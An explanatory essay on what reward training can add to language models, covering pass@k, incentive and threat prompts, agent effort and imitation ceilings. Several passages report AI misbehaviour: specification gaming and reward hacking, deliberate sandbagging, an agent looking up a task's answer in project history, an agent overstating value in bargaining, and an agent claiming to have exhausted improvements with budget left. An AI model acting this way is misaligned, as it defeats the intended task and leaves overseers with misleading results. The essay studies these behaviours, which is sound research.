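# Specification gaming and the limits of optimisation: what a reward signal can and cannot add to a model

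## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reward training is a stage in building an AI language model. The model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers disagree about what this stage can add. Some argue that training data and capacity (roughly, the size of the network and the computation it can carry out) determine what a model can do, so a stronger reward does not produce new abilities. On this view, it either makes better use of the model's existing abilities or leads to specification gaming, in which the model scores well without producing the result its designers wanted.

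A small experiment shows why people find this plausible. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a puzzle about a star-shaped network with ten branches, each ten points long. (RL is reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes reward training.) The model received a list of the connections and had to write out the path from the centre to the tip of a named branch. It earned a reward only for a correct path. The model wrote no correct paths before reward training, and it still wrote none after as many as 1,000 rounds. Three more elaborate training methods, designed for hard problems with rare rewards, also failed to produce a correct path.

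A larger reward would have changed nothing, because no attempt ever earned it. In the second half of the experiment, Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal number of easier puzzles, with five branches of five points. After reward training on this mix, the model solved the ten-branch puzzle too, with the same algorithm and the same kind of reward.

### How a language model learns and answers

Training starts by having a neural network learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across an enormous amount of text. The network is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and after this stage it is called a base model. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) explains that a base model continues text rather than answering it. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may well add more quiz questions, because quiz questions tend to come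 in lists.

Developers then usually fine-tune the model on instructions paired with good responses. The algorithm raises the probability of each token in those responses, which turns a text predictor into a model that responds to requests.

Reward training needs no demonstrations. The model writes its own attempts, a verifier judges them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights so that the model produces more of whatever the better attempts contained. A verifier is anything that judges an answer, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, a comparison with a known result, or a scoring model that has itself learned from examples. The starting model is the model just before this stage, sometimes a base model and often one that has already been fine-tuned.

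The attempts differ because answering involves chance. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks tokens other than the most likely ones. Reward training depends on this variety, since the algorithm can only reinforce one attempt over another if their scores differ. In one of Verma's own runs, every attempt failed and the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps, so there were no differences in score for the algorithm to use.

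### Two senses of "reward"

In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person wants and works for. A prompt can offer a model this kind of reward, such as a cash tip for a correct answer. The offer is text, so it may shift the probabilities of the tokens that follow, but it does not change the weights. The reward signal in training is a number that the algorithm uses to change the weights, and the model normally never receives it as input.

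Alex Turner (TurnTrout) based his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* on this difference. He imagines a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. That process does not automatically make the robot want button presses. Turner suggests the term "cognition-updater" instead, because "reward" has pleasant associations. He uses "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose getting reward over finishing the task when it could not do both. He expected that training would not generally produce such an agent.

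Turner has since narrowed parts of this. In 2023 he limited the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and include the usual methods for language models. According to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern had objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. In a later follow-up Turner also conceded that language models have already learned the concept of reward from text before reward training begins, so that training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts after all. It remains true that a training reward works by changing weights. A less noticed edit, from November 2022, matters more here. The original essay described reward as reinforcing computations that were already present, and Turner rewrote this because he had come to think that reward can do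 more.

A reward strengthens whatever behaviour earned it, including behaviour that exploits a loophole. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its main example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the arm for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top and was easier than picking the block up and placing it.

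Many people call specification gaming "reward hacking". Turner objects that the phrase also covers tampering with the reward itself, and a robot arm can flip a block without having a high score as its goal. A system that games its reward may still have learned something. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which astonished experts when the Go program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. Both were solutions that nobody had asked for, but the designers liked only Move 37. The claim that reward yields gaming "but no new ability" must therefore mean no new ability of the intended kind.

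### The premises

Nobody seems to defend the whole argument in one place. Put together from people who defend parts of it, it runs as follows:

1. A model's ability comes from its training data and its capacity.
2. A reward can act only on what the model already produces.
3. Motivation is not what a failing model is missing.
4. So more reward gives better use of existing ability, or gaming, and no new ability.

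Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defends premise 1 for language models, but not for all AI. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he writes that language models' capabilities come "overwhelmingly from pretraining", the text-prediction stage, though he grants that the small share from reward training was growing. He expects the most powerful future systems to be reinforcement learning agents that learn mainly from their own experience.

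Premise 2 has the most experimental work behind it. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training and concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can work out by reasoning. They found that distillation, training on a stronger model's answers, can exceed that limit, which fits premise 1 fairly well. Their claim concerns the methods of the time, and they called for better ones. Verma puts the same idea as a rule for practitioners: "RL amplifies successes. It cannot manufacture them." Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reports that, in a small training run on physics problems, reward raised the solve rate on a problem only once the model had produced a correct answer to it.

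Byrnes also supplies the reasoning for premise 3. People imitate others because they want to, whereas a pretrained language model imitates human text without wanting to, because its training built it to do that. The model in the star puzzle was not withholding a correct path until someone offered it an incentive. Still, the premise could be false in some cases. Human text contains both careless and careful answers, and a promise or a threat in the prompt might conceivably make a model more likely to give a careful one.

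The weak point in premise 2 is the word "already". The premise can hold for every update and still fail for the training run as a whole, because each update changes the answers the model produces, and the next update acts on those new answers. In the star puzzle, success on small stars changed the model until it began to produce correct paths through large ones. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar effect with partial credit. On a family of programming tasks where the model never passed all the tests, rewarding the share of tests passed raised the rate of full passes above zero, though it stayed under 1%. The experimenters then rewarded only full passes, and the rate climbed to nearly 100%.

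### The opposing thesis

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose in *Reward is enough* that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. They argue that a rich environment makes many demands even on an agent with a trivial goal. Suppose an agent receives one point for each round pebble it collects. To do this really well, it would need to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, use tools and vehicles, persuade people to help, and perhaps found a company.

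Their worked example is AlphaZero, a program for Go, chess and shogi. In Go its reward was zero until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it developed new opening sequences and learned how distant local fights affect one another, which earlier programmers had tried to build in piece by piece. Silver and colleagues also reverse premise 1. They argue that fixed data is what limits a system, because learning from a stored data set is enough only for problems already largely solved in the data. For example, a vast record of squirrels gathering nuts would not show how to build a nut harvester.

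The two sides disagree about less than their slogans suggest. Silver and colleagues accept that an agent's machinery limits its capacity. They do not guarantee how much experience learning would take, and they state that it fails in some environments that one can construct. The hypothesis describes what an agent would need to collect a great deal of reward, but leaves open whether a particular algorithm, from a particular starting point, will ever acquire it. Herbert Roitblat objected to that gap early on in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), calling the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless".

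AlphaZero also had an advantage over the star-puzzle model because it learned by playing against itself. One side wins every game of Go, so even a terrible player gets wins to learn from when its opponent is equally terrible. A language model facing a hard problem with a pass-or-fail verifier has no guaranteed wins, so AlphaZero's success is weak evidence about what happens when every attempt scores zero.

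### Measuring what a model can reach

To test premise 2, researchers need a measure of what a model can produce at all, as opposed to what it usually produces. They commonly use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) adopted the measure from earlier work and made it standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems, with software tests as the verifier.

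On three of their problems, the probability that a single answer from Codex passed the tests was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that decodes a scrambled string. If each answer is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Problem | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries |
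|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to each number | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sum the odd numbers | 0.17 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Decode the string | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Average (expected pass@k) | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

In practice nobody knows p, and plugging an estimate of it into that formula gives a biased result. Chen and colleagues instead draw n answers, where n is larger than k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With four answers, one of them correct, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

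A problem is reachable for a model if the model solves it at least once within a stated number of samples. Without a stated limit, "reachable in principle" excludes nothing, because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution given an astronomically large number of samples. Too few samples can make a solvable problem look unreachable. Codex can solve the string-decoding problem, but about 96% of the time it would fail in all of eight attempts. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat an answer that a finite search fails to find as unobserved rather than impossible.

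### Four meanings of "what training provides"

The conclusion that a model cannot exceed what its training provides can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

It may refer to the quality of the human data. That would imply the ceiling Verma describes, where a model that imitates a demonstrator can at best match the demonstrator. Anyone can test this by comparing a model with the people whose work it learned from.

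It may refer to the answers that the starting model can reach. Yue and colleagues mean it in this sense, which can be tested by comparing pass@k before and after training. Yang made a similar comparison for 20 released models and found that newly solvable problems added at most 2.1 percentage points to the score on any of four problem sets. That effect is small, but all 20 were trained from starting models that could already reason at length.

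A third meaning is what the network can compute in one pass. A transformer, the design behind most language models, sends each token through a fixed number of layers. If a task needs more sequential steps than the layers allow, no setting of the weights will solve it in a single pass, so no reward can train the model to do so. This limit can also be tested, and it applies only to a single pass. Prakash and Buvanesh note that transformers struggle to output the path through a star graph directly but can search for it if they write out intermediate reasoning. Writing out reasoning is one form of test-time compute, the computation spent on a question after training.

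Finally, the phrase may cover everything learned in training, including reward training. The claim is then close to a tautology. Anything a model can do after reward training counts as learned in training, so no result of reward training could contradict the claim. The claim excludes only improvement after training ends, for instance through search.

The star puzzle shows how easily people shift from one meaning to another. The trained model solved problems that the starting model had never solved in training, which is evidence against the claim about reachable answers. A defender can reply that training provided the ability, because the easier puzzles were training data. But those puzzles came without worked solutions. The model wrote every correct path itself, and the reward selected those paths. Crediting the result to "training" in this sense counts the reward's contribution as part of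 what training provides, which means giving up the claim that reward adds nothing.

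## Whether promises, threats or urging improve a model's answers

Premise 3 is that motivation is not what a failing model is missing. It is hard to test because "not trying" can describe several failures. A model may lack the ability to do a task with the computation available. It may have the ability but put in too little effort, where effort means the tokens it writes, its attempts and its tool calls. Or it may be unwilling, meaning it refuses the task or does something else.

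These failures can all produce the same score. A model that gives up after one web search gets a zero, whether ten searches would have found the answer or even a thousand would have failed. A promise of money might conceivably increase a model's effort or willingness, but it cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

### Tips and threats

People have offered chatbots tips and threatened them since at least 2023. Early results encouraged this, including a report that year by Cheng Li and colleagues that emotional phrases could improve a model's performance. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, has also said that "models tend to do better if you threaten them".

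Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, tested whether promises and threats improve the answers of five models from Google and OpenAI. They used 198 very hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 100 engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine versions of the prompt, one plain and eight with added pressure. Two of the eight offered tips, of a thousand dollars and a trillion dollars. Others threatened to punch the model, report it to HR or kick a puppy. One contained an email warning that the model would have to be shut down unless it got the question right in all 100 trials.

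On average, the added pressure made no meaningful difference. Only 5 of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt were statistically significant on the science questions, and 10 of 40 on the engineering questions. The shutdown email lowered both Gemini models' engineering scores because they tended to respond to the email instead of the question. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash made a notable gain, scoring nearly 10 points higher on engineering with a story about earning a billion dollars for a mother's cancer treatment. That prompt also called the model an expert and told it to complete the task fully, so the money may not have caused the gain.

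Accuracy on single questions changed much more, by as much as 36 percentage points up and 35 down. Part of that spread is probably chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, the difference between two sets of 25 answers has a standard error of about 14 points. With hundreds of questions and eight variants, some differences will be large. Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which questions a given prompt would help.

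In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as counting the zeros in a table, decoding letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles. They gave each task to 23 models, 20 times per prompt. Average accuracy was 68.6% when the prompt offered 50 cents per correct answer, 68.1% when it stated that there was no pay, and 68.5% when it did not mention pay. Telling the models to act as human participants made no difference either. Accuracy depended far more on the choice of model. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the Sudoku puzzles, while the average across all 23 models was 25%.

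Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have "no effort margin to adjust", because each query sets off a fixed computational process. This goes too far, because a model can do more computation by generating more tokens, even if the computation per token is fixed. Their experiment also limited how much effort could vary. They set reasoning effort to "high" on models with an adjustable setting, capped each response at 2,048 tokens including reasoning, and marked anything longer as wrong. A model that reacted to the bonus by reasoning at greater length could have lost points.

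Newer tests have found little benefit from emotional phrasing. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put short expressions of happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise in front of questions from six benchmarks. Accuracy usually stayed close to what the three models achieved without them, and strengthening "I am angry" to "I am extremely angry" made little difference. The researchers then trained a small program to pick an emotion for each question, which gave more reliable gains. Since no single emotion helped consistently, the program was probably finding wordings that happened to suit particular questions rather than making the model work harder.

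### Offering a model what it prefers

Money may be the wrong thing to offer. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured what each of seven models preferred. They had the models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as which country's people to save from terminal illness, and fitted a ranking to the choices. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices held back from the fitting.

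The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a specified outcome if the entry won. In each pair of prompts, one offered an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the results without seeing the offers. Excluding ties, the entries written for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even an offer to save 1,000 lives did not produce better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

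Plain urging did improve the models' answers. Zhou and Ackerman kept the competition and the offer the same and added a passage stressing how important the contest was and how good the entry had to be. The urged entries won 76.8% of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" helped less, with a win rate of 61.2%.

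Length may explain some of this gain. Urged essays were about 17 words longer and urged incident reports about 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer entries. But a separate AI grader also found that the urged essays had deeper arguments and the urged translations were more fluent, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gain also seems to depend on the type of task. Before settling on writing, the same researchers tried a strongly worded prompt on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, and scores did not improve.

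Urging and offers may have different effects because an instruction to write an outstanding essay describes the text that should follow, and a model fine-tuned to follow instructions can act on that description. An offer to save pandas contains no information about what a better essay would look like.

### Where preferences do matter

Preferences have a clearer effect on a model's willingness to help. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible donation recipients. All five tended to recommend the recipients they ranked highly, and refused to give advice more often when the choice involved recipients they ranked low.

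Slama and colleagues tested whether models answered more accurately when a recipient they preferred stood to benefit. They told the models that a correct answer would let a user donate winnings to a named recipient, then asked yes-or-no questions about short passages. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, by less than one percentage point. One did slightly worse, and two showed no significant relationship. The researchers found no effect on harder tasks involving web research and cybersecurity, but they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

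A stated consequence can make a model's work worse. When Zhou and Ackerman told models that success would lead to a harmful outcome, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written with no stated outcome, even after the researchers removed refusals. Incentives can also change a model's strategy. In a bargaining game in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026), an agent could claim more of a shared resource by overstating its value. Penalties reduced overstatement in five of six models. The penalties changed which move was best for the agent, so the models needed no new ability to respond to them.

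A model may also underperform deliberately, so a low score is not proof of inability.

### Asking models how motivated they are

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct challenge to premise 3 in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, where they argue that models behave as if they have motivation. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate their motivation from 0 to 100 for about 1,300 small tasks, and another model graded the finished work. Higher ratings correlated with better grades (average correlations of 0.33 to 0.41) and, more weakly, with longer answers (0.18 to 0.30). Given a choice of two tasks, the models tended to pick the one they had rated higher in a separate session.

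The correlations do not show that motivation caused the better work. The tasks included counting from one to a billion, which a model will probably rate low and will not finish. Nahum and colleagues also found that the ratings partly followed the models' self-reported ability at a task. A rating could therefore be a rough forecast of success, which would correlate with grades even if motivation had no effect on them.

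The experiments with added sentences are better evidence because the tasks stayed the same. Telling the model that the task was probably too difficult and that there was "no point in trying hard" reliably lowered the grades and shortened the answers. A promise of $1,000 and other encouragements raised the models' reported motivation but improved only some models' work. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a gain for every model except Llama 3.1.

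The discouraging sentence is close to an instruction to do less, and models follow instructions. The results therefore show that a prompt can reduce effort, which contradicts the claim that effort is fixed. They are much weaker evidence that models have unused ability that the right incentive would bring out.

### Agents that stop too early

Effort can vary more in an agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser in a loop until it submits an answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) compares two agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web-research questions in Chinese and a limit on tool calls. The standard agent used its page-reading tool less than once per ten questions on average, and its accuracy levelled off at 30.7% once the budget reached 30. The other agent, whose set-up tracked the budget and checked its answers, used its tools more and kept improving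 as the budget grew, so 30.7% was not the limit of the model's ability.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also left part of its budget unused in a task where it had to write instructions for a poem-writing model and work out what a hidden judge liked. It could request a limited number of scores from the judge, and it used a smaller share of them when the limit was higher. Telling it to "work harder" whenever it tried to finish was not very effective. In 13 of 15 runs it eventually claimed to have run out of improvements, with more than half the budget left on average. Barring it from finishing until it had used 95% of the budget led it to waste scores on instructions it had already tested.

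Replacing the agent with a fresh copy each time it submitted, and passing on its notes and files, worked much better. This roughly doubled the final score when combined with general advice and an assurance that high scores were possible. The advice and assurance also helped without the replacements. They did not make the agent request more scores, but it wrote more tokens for each score it received.

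More budget does not always help. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) describes agents that had to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper tool. Of 60 runs, 21 ran out of budget before the agent submitted its work. Some of these runs improved substantially when the experimenters let them continue, but the number of tools that clearly fell short of the original model dropped only from 48 to 47. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, by contrast, often submitted poor work early in the run.

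Agents can also persist for too long. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), raising the limit from 8 to 16 actions roughly doubled the number of calls that small models made to a failing source, but the models succeeded no more often. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found that leading models also kept working on tasks they were unlikely to finish, and that stopping early would have saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs. A general lack of motivation would not explain why agents stop too soon on some tasks and too late on others. They seem to be poor at judging when more work is worthwhile.

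Many models now have a reasoning-effort setting, which changes how much computation they use without changing their weights. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, found that higher settings often solved more tasks, though they failed on some that lower settings had solved. Higher settings also changed how agents worked. On a set of software repairs where the project's history could reveal the correct fix, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol looked at the fix in 15.9% of tasks on the low setting and 75.0% on the highest. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate on the highest setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, which shows that some of the apparent benefit of effort had come from looking up the answer.

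### Why training reduces the need for persuasion

*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that changing a model's effort setting altered the length of its reasoning only modestly, and suggests that training largely determines how much reasoning each question gets.

Reward training can change those habits directly. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems when it checks its work and 40% when it does not, but it checks only one answer in ten. Because checked attempts succeed more often, training makes checking more likely. After enough rounds, the model checks almost every time, so a prompt urging it to check makes little difference.

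*The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* proposes, more generally, that if a model can do a task and people can check the result, existing training methods can usually get the model to do it. (Sandbagging means performing below one's ability.) The essay cites researcher Carl Shulman's comparison to a spy on the Manhattan Project, who could do useful work and keep his loyalties because nobody was altering his brain each time he helped or hindered the project. Training does alter a model in roughly this way.

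The essay treats the hypothesis as plausible but unproven. The main problem it raises is a task that nobody knows how to demonstrate and on which the model never succeeds, because the reward then has nothing to reinforce, as in the star puzzle. Training is also less likely to fix low effort on tasks it does not cover or cannot score accurately. This may be why urging improved essays, which have no answer key, but not scores on science and mathematics tests. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest, about preferences, that training models to be helpful may push them to do well regardless of who benefits.

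Premise 3 is therefore too broad if "motivation" includes effort. The agent stuck at 30.7% was failing questions that the same model could answer with a better set-up. Urging can sometimes get a model to write more or continue with a task for longer, and the extra computation can turn a failure into a success. But the experiments on tips, threats and urging compared average accuracy or judged quality. They do not show that urging lets a model solve a problem it would otherwise fail on every attempt, given the same number of tokens and tool calls.

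## Whether a model can outperform the people it learned from

Under certain assumptions, a model trained on human text can be no better than the humans who wrote it. These assumptions often fail for real models, sometimes even when the models are trained without any reward. Many people nevertheless take premise 1, about training data and capacity, to mean that the limit always holds.

### The imitation ceiling

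Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a precise version of the ceiling. Suppose that k experts answer questions, that each of them is equally likely to have answered any given question, and that a model learns the resulting mixture perfectly. Its probability of giving answer y to question x is then the average of the experts' probabilities:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) [f₁(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)]

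The model's average score is therefore the average of the experts' scores, which cannot be higher than the best expert's score. If three experts are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the model is right 60% of the time. More data of the same kind or a larger network would not help, because the model already copies the experts perfectly.

The proof assumes that a program draws the model's answers with exactly the probabilities the model learned. It also assumes that experts do not write more about the subjects they know. If either assumption is false, a model can beat every expert it learned from.

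### How a model can average out mistakes

Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With eleven such people, the majority is right about 92% of the time. These figures illustrate the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) states the theorem as follows. The majority converges on the correct answer as the group grows, provided that each member is right more than half the time and the errors are independent.

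A language model trained on many people's answers can reproduce the result of a majority vote, because it gives the highest probability to the answer that most people gave. At a temperature of 1, a program samples answers with the probabilities the model learned, including those of mistaken answers. At a temperature near zero, it almost always picks the most probable answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained small language models, with 50 million weights each, on text records of games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models learned to predict the next character of the game record, and were given no board, rules or player ratings. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three levels of difficulty.

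At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 500-point lead should score about 95% of the points, so the model capped at 1000 was much stronger than anyone whose games it was trained on. The models surpassed their caps only at low temperatures.

Much of the gain came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. A weak player may play reasonably until a single blunder loses the game, and different players blunder in different ways. The low temperature filters out moves that only a few players would make.

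The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its data was not diverse enough. In common positions, moves varied less in the games with higher caps, so there were fewer individual errors to cancel out. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble an error-prone 2000-rated one. This is plausible, but three models are too few to establish it. Two models trained on different games both ended up near 1500, so that rating may also have been close to the limit for a network of this size playing without a board.

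A model can learn the right answer even when most people get it wrong, provided they are wrong in different ways. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a fictional world and simulated experts who each knew 20% of its facts and held false beliefs about the rest. With 100 experts, about 20 gave the right answer for a typical fact, while the other 80 were spread over many wrong ones. A model trained on the writing of these 100 experts got more than 80% of the facts right at temperature zero, but did little better than a single expert at temperature 1.

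Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could. In the chess experiment, some of the players had to be finding the good moves already.

### Shared mistakes and specialists

Voting fails when most people make the same mistake. If 70% of writers believe a myth and 30% know the truth, the model is right 30% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near zero, it repeats the myth every time, so lowering the temperature makes it less accurate than the average writer.

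Voting also helps less when the voters' errors partly overlap. According to *Model Capability Dominates*, N votes are worth N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent ones, and adding more voters can never raise the total above 3.4. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that voting gains nothing if the errors are perfectly correlated.

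*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) measured this overlap in 15 language models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. A majority vote among people who learned from the same faulty textbook would have the same problem.

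A model that imitates several specialists can outperform each of them. Suppose a lawyer is right about law 90% of the time and about medicine 30% of the time, and a doctor is the reverse. On a test split evenly between the subjects, each scores 60%. If the lawyer writes 90% of the legal text and the doctor writes 90% of the medical text, a model that perfectly imitates their combined writing scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%, even at a temperature of 1. The gain depends on people writing more about what they know.

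Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model can outperform the people it learned from, using simulated experts who knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about what they knew. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

They also asked questions that no single expert could answer, such as where a book's author was born, when one expert knew who wrote the book and another knew that person's birthplace. The model got 34% of these questions right, or more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. It had first practised on 80,000 two-step facts that individual experts did know. The model therefore produced correct answers that none of its sources had, although the data contained every piece of them. These experiments show that premise 1 is false if it means that the best individual writer sets the limit, but they do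 not contradict it if it means that the data as a whole does.

### Predicting text can be harder than writing it

The ceiling proof concerns only the answers a model gives, so it does not limit what the model may have to work out to produce them. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The writer picks 53 and 61, multiplies them and writes "3233, 53, 61". A model reading from left to right sees 3233 first and has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, scientists writing a paper only report what happened in their experiment, while a model has to predict the result from the description. Training therefore continues to favour better prediction even after a model is as capable as the people who wrote the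 text.

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested a small version of this question. A program generated a table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols would follow each of the others, and used it to produce a sequence of 512 symbols. The researchers then trained a model to predict the sequence with some rows of the table hidden. The program only had to look up the probabilities, while the model had to estimate the hidden ones from the symbols it had seen so far. The model learned to do this, although the program contained no method for estimating them.

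The argument is limited because a training objective may favour an ability that a network will never acquire. Yudkowsky himself accepts that GPT models will not learn to factor large numbers this way. In a harder test by Finzi and colleagues, the computation needed to learn the task grew exponentially with the number of hidden bits. Commenters on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* similarly argued that the best possible score on an objective is a poor guide to the score a particular system will reach.

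They also disputed his claim that predicting internet text is harder than being human, because the tasks people face can also exceed human ability. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that, according to one theory in neuroscience, brains also learn by predicting sensory input. Models and people may therefore both face a very demanding prediction task.

A model may also get better at prediction without giving better answers. Yudkowsky compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to predict their errors, and who makes those errors when she plays them even though she is less error-prone herself. A model that predicts a mistaken textbook well will likewise reproduce its mistakes, even if it could have worked out the truth. His argument is therefore compatible with the imitation ceiling, because a model's answers may be no better than its sources even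 when the abilities it uses to produce them are greater. A reward might then bring out an ability that no human writer had, without adding anything to the model.

### Whether processing data can create information

A more general objection is that a model cannot get more out of its data than the data contains. The usual support for this is the data processing inequality. Let X be what the model should learn about, D the data, and Z a model trained on D and nothing else. Then

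I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For example, no processing of a blurred photograph can recover a digit of a number plate that left no trace in the image. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) applies the inequality to groups of AI agents. A hundred reports based on one file contain no more evidence than the file does, although further processing may bring out more of what it contains.

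*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) discusses models that train on their own output. Each version depends only on the previous version and some random numbers, so its information about the task cannot increase. The paper describes a model that judged whether answers met certain requirements and then trained on its own verdicts. Although the answers stayed the same, the model became stricter with each round of training, until it rejected nearly all of them.

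An outside signal changes the result. If S is a verifier's feedback, the limit for the next version of the model becomes

I(X; Z_next) ≤ I(X; Z) + I(X; S | Z)

where the last term is what the feedback adds to what the model already knows. Suppose a model considers four answers equally likely. A verifier that identifies the correct one supplies two bits. The inequality therefore limits a model that learns only from itself, but it does not rule out learning from a good verifier.

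The inequality also counts everything that follows from the data as already known. A 600-digit product of two primes determines its factors, so by this measure anyone who has the number has all the information about its factors, even though finding them can be very hard. Finzi and colleagues argue that the measure assumes an observer with unlimited computation, and they propose another, epiplexity, for learners with limited computation.

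To define it, they consider every program that can predict the data within a time limit, and choose the one that minimises

(length of the program) + (expected bits needed to encode the data using its predictions)

The epiplexity of the data is the length of that program, and it measures how much structure a learner can find within the time limit. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random to the learner.

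Finzi and colleagues showed the difference with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and the states of its two neighbours. They started with random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
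|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving with more computation | High | Medium |

All three rules are equally short, and an observer with unlimited computation could run them. For the limited learner, running rule 54 created patterns worth learning, but running rule 30 created only apparent noise. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), an earlier measure from other researchers, predictive V-information, also allows computation to create usable information.

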